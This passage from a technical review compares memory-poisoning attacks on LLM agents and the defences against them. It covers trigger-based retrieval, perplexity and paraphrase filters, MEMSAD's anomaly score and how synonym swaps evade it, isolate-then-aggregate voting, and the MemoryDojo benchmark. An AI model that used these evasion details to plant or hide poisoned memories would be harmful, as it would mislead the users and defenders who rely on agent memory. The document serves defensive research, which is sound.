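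MemPoison succeeded in every case at every k that Wang and colleagues tried. When an agent retrieves ten entries, at least five are benign under every attack, so the mix of retrieved entries can't fully explain this result. One possible reason is that MemPoison's stored statement ties the malicious content to the name in the query, so the model may treat it as more relevant than the other entries.

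A larger k can also reduce accuracy for users who never type a trigger. With MINJA, accuracy on queries without a trigger fell sharply as k rose, because the agent retrieved more of the malicious records for those queries.

### Which comparisons between papers are invalid

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect how the number of entries matters.

| Study | Benign entries | Poisoned entries | How the agent ranks entries | What counts as retrieval |
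|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 700 to about 23,000 | 1 to 32 | Cosine similarity | Every retrieved entry is poisoned |
| Sunil and colleagues | 0 or 6 at the start | 2 or 4 attack queries | Edit distance | No clearly separate rate |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 to 8,000 | 1 to 5 | Embedding similarity | A poisoned entry is in the top k |
| Tian and colleagues | Grows during the test | 1 | Embeddings and keywords | The record is in the prompt |
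| Zang and colleagues | 100 to 3,000 | 1 planted text | Depends on the memory system | An entry from the planted text is in the top k |

AgentPoison's 62% with one poisoned entry and MemPoison's 95% don't show which attack works better against a large store, because the agents, stores and triggers were different, and the criteria for success may have been too. Wang and colleagues' comparison keeps more of these constant, but they adapted AgentPoison to a setting it wasn't designed for.

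The whole difference between MINJA's original 76.8% success rate and the later 6.7% can't be attributed to correct records, because the original average covers several agents and uses GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while the later figure is for GPT-4o-mini on one question. The valid comparison is within Sunil and colleagues' experiment, where success fell from 62% to 6.7%. That result may not carry over to an agent that compares embeddings, because a long addition to a query always increases the edit distance but may barely change the query's meaning.

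Sunil and colleagues use "injection success" for two different measurements. For GPT-4o-mini, they report that it fell from 100% to 26.7% when they added correct records, and they attribute the drop to the agent selecting the malicious records less often, which is a change in retrieval. For Llama, they use the term for whether the agent accepted the records into memory. Neither figure is directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' injection rate.

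The "@" in reported retrieval rates also means different things in different papers. In the papers by Wang and colleagues and by Zang and colleagues, "@5" means that the agent retrieved five entries for each query, so a larger number gives the poisoned entry more chances to be included. In Tian and colleagues' paper, "@10" means an average over the first ten queries after the attack, so a fall from "@1" to "@10" shows the attack weakening over time.

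## Defences against optimised entries, and what they miss

A large store of ordinary entries does little to stop a well-optimised trigger, so a defender has to detect the poisoned entry or limit its effect. Some defences look for odd wording, some compare each new entry with users' queries, and some restrict how much a single entry can influence the answer.

### Screening queries for odd wording

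Gradient searches often produce strings that no person would write. A perplexity filter uses a small language model to measure the perplexity of each text and rejects any text above a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also rejects more harmless text with unusual wording, such as codes and abbreviations.

Chen and colleagues put such a filter in front of two of their agents. In a separate test, they had a language model rephrase each query before retrieval to break up any trigger. The table shows the percentage of cases that ended in the attacker's outcome. The undefended figures come from the main tests with GPT-3.5 and the contrastive retriever, and the setup of those tests may not exactly match that of the defence tests.

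| Agent and attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, GCG | 37.8 | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Driving, BadChain | 44.0 | 43.0 | 36.9 |
| Driving, AgentPoison | 56.8 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| Questions, GCG | 38.4 | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| Questions, BadChain | 52.9 | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| Questions, AgentPoison | 58.6 | 61.2 | 62.0 |

On the driving agent, AgentPoison kept more than four-fifths of its success under either defence, while GCG lost most of its success. AgentPoison's coherence loss probably helped, since it favours triggers that are probable under a language model. BadChain's trigger, which a language model generates without gradients, also passed the filter on this agent.

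The question-answering results are less informative because the 24–28% that remained for GCG may be the agent's ordinary mistakes. AgentPoison did slightly better with the defences than without them, which suggests noise or a difference in settings.

Chen and colleagues conclude that AgentPoison withstands both defences, but this comparison omits their health-record agent. In their fuller results, rephrasing cut the attack's retrieval success on that agent from 98.9% to 34.0% and its end-to-end success from 58.3% to 17.0%. The trigger for that agent is two unrelated words, which rephrasing can easily drop or change. The driving agent's trigger reads like a normal instruction, so rephrasing is more likely to keep its meaning.

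With rephrasing, accuracy on plain queries was 0.9 points higher for the driving agent and 2.2 points higher for the health records agent than when they were attacked without a defence. For the question answering agent, it was 5.6 points lower.

### Screening and rewriting what the agent stores

Wang and colleagues applied a perplexity filter to memory entries instead of queries. They used GPT-2 to score each candidate entry before the agent stored it. The table gives end-to-end success for three attacks, and the agent's accuracy on plain queries under MemPoison.

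| Highest perplexity allowed | MemPoison | AgentPoison | MINJA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 150 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

The strictest filter stopped AgentPoison completely and more than halved MemPoison's success. However, it also discarded useful memories, and accuracy was 15 points lower than with the loosest filter. An attacker could run GPT-2 on several versions of the planted statement and submit one that passes. Wang and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

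The paper does not name the memory system behind these figures, but it was probably verbatim storage. AgentPoison reached 0.39 with the filter at its loosest threshold, but never exceeded 0.31 in the main tests on a system that extracts memories, and adding a filter should not make an attack more successful. The results therefore probably measure the filter by itself, without the accidental protection that memory extraction gives against many triggers.

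In a second test, a language model paraphrased both the candidate entries and the later queries. AgentPoison's success rate fell to zero with all four paraphrasing models, and MINJA's was 27–30%. MemPoison still succeeded in 77–89% of cases. Its trigger resembles a name, and a paraphraser has to keep names to avoid damaging ordinary memories about people and places. Accuracy on plain queries was 76–82%, compared with about 90% or more for an undefended agent in most of the main tests. Paraphrasing both entries and queries seems to lose details that the agent needs.

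A defender can also ask a language model whether an entry looks malicious. Gowda gave GPT-4o-mini 20 poisoned and 50 benign entries for each of three attacks, and it classified every one correctly. Each check took about 1.2 seconds. The poisoned entries contained obvious commands, though, such as instructions to override safety checks. A planted statement that reads like a personal preference would be a harder test. The benign sample was also small, and a model that wrongly flags about 5% of benign entries could still make no errors on 50 of them.

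### Comparing a new entry with recent queries

Gowda's own defence, MEMSAD, ignores wording and looks at the entry's embedding. It rests on the idea that a poisoned entry has to lie close to the queries it targets. The defender keeps a history H of recent queries and gives each candidate entry c an anomaly score:

s(c) = max cos(E(c), E(q)), over all q in H

The defender also scores a sample of known benign entries and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. MEMSAD rejects the candidate if

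s(c) > μ + κσ,

where κ controls how strict the check is. The main tests use κ = 2. If benign entries average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the threshold is 0.50.

The version Gowda recommends averages this maximum with the mean cosine over the whole history, to catch entries that are moderately close to many queries. Suppose the threshold for this combined score is also 0.50. An entry with a maximum of 0.72 and a mean of 0.36 scores 0.54, so MEMSAD rejects it. An entry with the same maximum but a mean of 0.20 scores 0.46 and gets through. An attack on one unusual subject can therefore be harder to detect than an attack on a common one.

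Gowda's main theorem concerns the simpler score. Let e be the entry's embedding, scaled to length 1, and let q* be the query in the history that is closest to it. The anomaly score and the retrieval similarity are then both e · E(q*), so they have the same gradient, and a small change to the embedding that lowers one also lowers the other. Gowda calls this gradient coupling and argues that evading detection must make the entry harder to retrieve.

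The coupling does not hold in the same way for the recommended combined score. If an attacker raises the maximum by 0.02 and lowers the mean by 0.06, the combined score falls by 0.02 even though the entry is closer to its target. Gowda claims to rule this out by assuming that the gradients of the maximum and the mean do not conflict too strongly. But that assumption implies only that the gradients of the combined score and the maximum point in broadly similar directions, so some changes can still lower one and raise the other.

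### Where the guarantee fails

The argument holds only if the history contains the targeted query or one much like it. An attack with a trigger does not meet this condition, because ordinary users have never typed the trigger. In the toy store from the first section, the plain query about Lisbon has a cosine of 0.96 with the harmless entry about aisle seats and 0.00 with the poisoned entry P. If the history contains only that query, P looks the least suspicious of all the entries. P's score rises to 0.96 after a triggered query enters the history, but by then the agent has already stored P.

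A second problem is that an attacker can give up some similarity to the target query as long as the poisoned entry still ranks above the benign entries. Gowda addresses this with a "certified detection radius", which is meant to guarantee detection when the poisoned entry's cosine with the target query exceeds that of the best benign entry by more than κσ + η, where η allows for error in the estimated threshold.

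That condition isn't sufficient. In an invented example, every benign entry resembles some recent query, so benign scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.80. The target query is about a new subject, and no benign entry has a cosine above 0.10 with it. The poisoned entry has a cosine of 0.40 with the target query and a lower cosine with every other query. It leads the benign entries by at least 0.30, more than the required 0.10 + η if η is 0.04, but its score is 0.40, half the threshold. The condition compares entries on a single query, but the threshold depends on each benign entry's best match among all recent queries.

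Gowda does acknowledge a different weakness, that attackers can evade detection by swapping words for synonyms. In one test, the attacker knew the threshold and made about four or five swaps per entry. The swaps changed similarity by only 0.01 to 0.02 and left retrieval success the same, but 80–100% of the entries evaded detection. Changes this small can only help an entry evade detection if it was already close to the threshold. The threshold itself can easily be off by more than that when it is calibrated on 50 benign entries, as in the main tests, and Gowda observed an error of 0.027.

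The size of this loophole is uncertain because published results conflict. In one comparison, all of AgentPoison's entries and 80% of MINJA's evade detection after the swaps, while in another, MEMSAD still detects all of AgentPoison's and 80% of MINJA's. Different calibration may explain part of the disagreement.

An extended version, MEMSAD+, also compares the frequencies of short letter sequences in an entry with those in benign entries. It raised detection of InjecMEM's entries from 20% to 60%, and from 0% to 40% after synonym swaps.

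### How much MEMSAD detects, and what it rejects by mistake

In the main tests, with 1,000 synthetic benign entries, MEMSAD detected 40% of MINJA's entries, 20% of InjecMEM's and none of AgentPoison's. It detected all of AgentPoison's when Gowda calibrated it on queries that contained the trigger. A defender who has such queries already has examples of the attack, so this result doesn't show that MEMSAD can find an unknown trigger. MEMSAD could still help clean up a store after someone discovers the trigger.

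Gowda reports no false alarms in the main tests. A separate experiment that varied the calibration queries gave much worse results. The table shows the percentage of benign entries that MEMSAD flagged.

| Queries used for calibration | AgentPoison test | MINJA test |
|---|---|---|
| From the same domain | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Half from the same domain | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Random | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| From another domain | 97.4 | 97.4 |

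An agent would refuse to store roughly one in eleven to one in seven ordinary memories even with suitable queries, and would store almost nothing with unsuitable queries. The latter could happen without any attack if an assistant's user takes up a new subject. The problem arises because the score measures resemblance to a user's queries, which is also what makes a memory useful.

A looser check can also let poisoned content spread between agents. Gowda simulated 20 agents that share a memory containing five planted entries. With the looser setting, κ = 2, poisoned content reached 90% of the agents after 14 steps, as fast as with no defence. MEMSAD only reduced the number of new poisoned entries that the agents wrote, from 23 to 18. With the stricter setting, κ = 1, nothing spread, but it is unclear why, since the check reportedly caught only two of the five planted entries. In a related test,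 the stricter setting also rejected 10% of benign entries.

Gowda combines MEMSAD with two other checks and rejects an entry if any of them flags it. One compares the entry with 16 fixed questions about the agent's domain. The other flags entries that lack a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that the defender adds to legitimate entries. Gowda reports that the combination detects every poisoned entry with no false alarms.

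Both figures are doubtful. The check against fixed questions flags 1% of benign entries by itself, and adding more checks can't reduce that. The perfect detection rate depends mainly on the watermark, which Gowda says fails when the agent stores content automatically, because the attacker's text then enters by the normal route. Without the watermark, the other two checks detect 40% and 7% of MINJA's entries, so together they could catch at most 47%.

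### The dispute over how to test AgentPoison

Gowda also argues that earlier reproductions of AgentPoison tested it incorrectly because their queries lacked the trigger. In Gowda's experiments, adding the trigger raised the cosine similarity between the query and the planted entry from about 0.45 to 0.78, which explains the rise in retrieval success from 0.25 to 1.00 mentioned earlier.

Attacks that rely on a trigger, such as AgentPoison, should be tested on queries that contain it. Plain queries measure how often the poisoned entry is retrieved by accident, which the attacker wants to keep low. A benchmark that used only plain queries would therefore rank AgentPoison too low, and a defence tested on it could look effective merely because the attack was never activated.

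But Gowda does not name the reproductions, so readers cannot tell which published results need correcting. The problem does not affect Chen and colleagues' own figures or Wang and colleagues' comparison, both of which use triggered queries.

The new figure of 1.00 is also not a correction of Chen and colleagues' average of 81.2%, because Gowda used a looser measure of success. Gowda planted five entries among 1,000 and counted a success if any of them appeared in the top five. The attack also seems to differ. Gowda starts from a "centroid passage", apparently one near the middle of the target queries, whereas the original method pushes triggered queries away from ordinary ones. This may be why a quarter of plain queries retrieved a poisoned entry.

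### Limiting the influence of each retrieved entry

A defence can also stop poisoned entries from controlling the answer after they are retrieved. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* with a method called isolate-then-aggregate. Normally the language model reads all the retrieved passages together, so an instruction in one can affect how the model treats the rest. With isolate-then-aggregate, the model answers from each passage separately, and the system then combines either the keywords in the answers or the model's probabilities for the next token.

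A simple vote shows why this can give a guarantee. Among the benign passages, let a be the number that support the correct answer and b the number that support the most popular wrong one. If the attacker controls m of the retrieved passages, the worst they can do is give all m votes to that wrong answer. The correct answer therefore wins whenever

a > b + m.

| Retrieved passages | Poisoned (m) | Correct (a) | Wrong (b) | Correct answer guaranteed? |
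|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Yes, 4 > 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Yes, 3 > 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | No, 2 < 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | No, 0 < 5 |

The guarantee holds however the attacker wrote the passages, because each passage has only one vote, even if gradient optimisation gets it retrieved or makes the model more likely to follow it.

Chen and colleagues object that AgentPoison can fill every place in the results, as in the last row, leaving no benign answers to count. They say the attack can "easily bypass" this defence but do not test it. The objection applies only if the attacker has planted at least k entries. For example, AgentPoison planted two in the health-record agent's memory, so an agent that retrieved five would get at least three benign ones.

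Those benign entries might not help much, however. AgentPoison's trigger moves the query far from ordinary entries, so the benign entries that fill the remaining places may be unrelated to the user's request. Isolation would then prevent the poisoned entries from influencing how the model reads the others, but there might still be no correct answers to vote for.

A rule that requires retrieved entries to agree suits personal memory less well than Wikipedia, where several passages may support the same answer. A user may have mentioned a peanut allergy only once, and if the other four retrieved entries are about other things, the rule could discard the fact that matters most. Isolation also requires a separate model run for each retrieved entry.

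A-MemGuard (2025), a defence designed for agent memory, also checks for consensus among the retrieved entries. Gowda did not compare it with MEMSAD because A-MemGuard's code was not public.

### Tests on current memory systems

Recent work on agents with newer models mostly tests planted text that was not optimised with gradients. Wang and colleagues' Hermes experiment is an exception. *MemoryDojo*, by Yang and colleagues, is a broader test of how long a poisoned memory keeps working, but it uses no gradient optimisation.

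The benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks, built from AgentDojo's tasks. The agent starts each task with a fresh prompt, so the attacker's text can influence later tasks only through memory. In 31 of the sequences, the agent first stores a history of harmless conversations, averaging 48 sessions, so that its memory is more crowded.

Yang and colleagues measure an attack's success in two ways. Behavioural reach is the share of sequences in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim at least once after the injection. Task-level reach is the share of all later tasks in which it does so. Suppose two sequences each have ten later tasks, and the agent carries out the attacker's aim in three tasks of the first sequence and none of the second. Behavioural reach is then 50%, and task-level reach is 15%.

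All five memory systems in the benchmark were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. The researchers also recorded whether an agent retrieved the malicious entry it first stored or a later one with the same content. Copies can appear when an agent follows a poisoned entry and saves a record of what it did, or when the memory system merges the malicious content into a harmless entry. A defender who deletes the original entry may therefore leave working copies behind. Those copies are in the agent's own words, so they may also pass a filter that looks for unnatural text.
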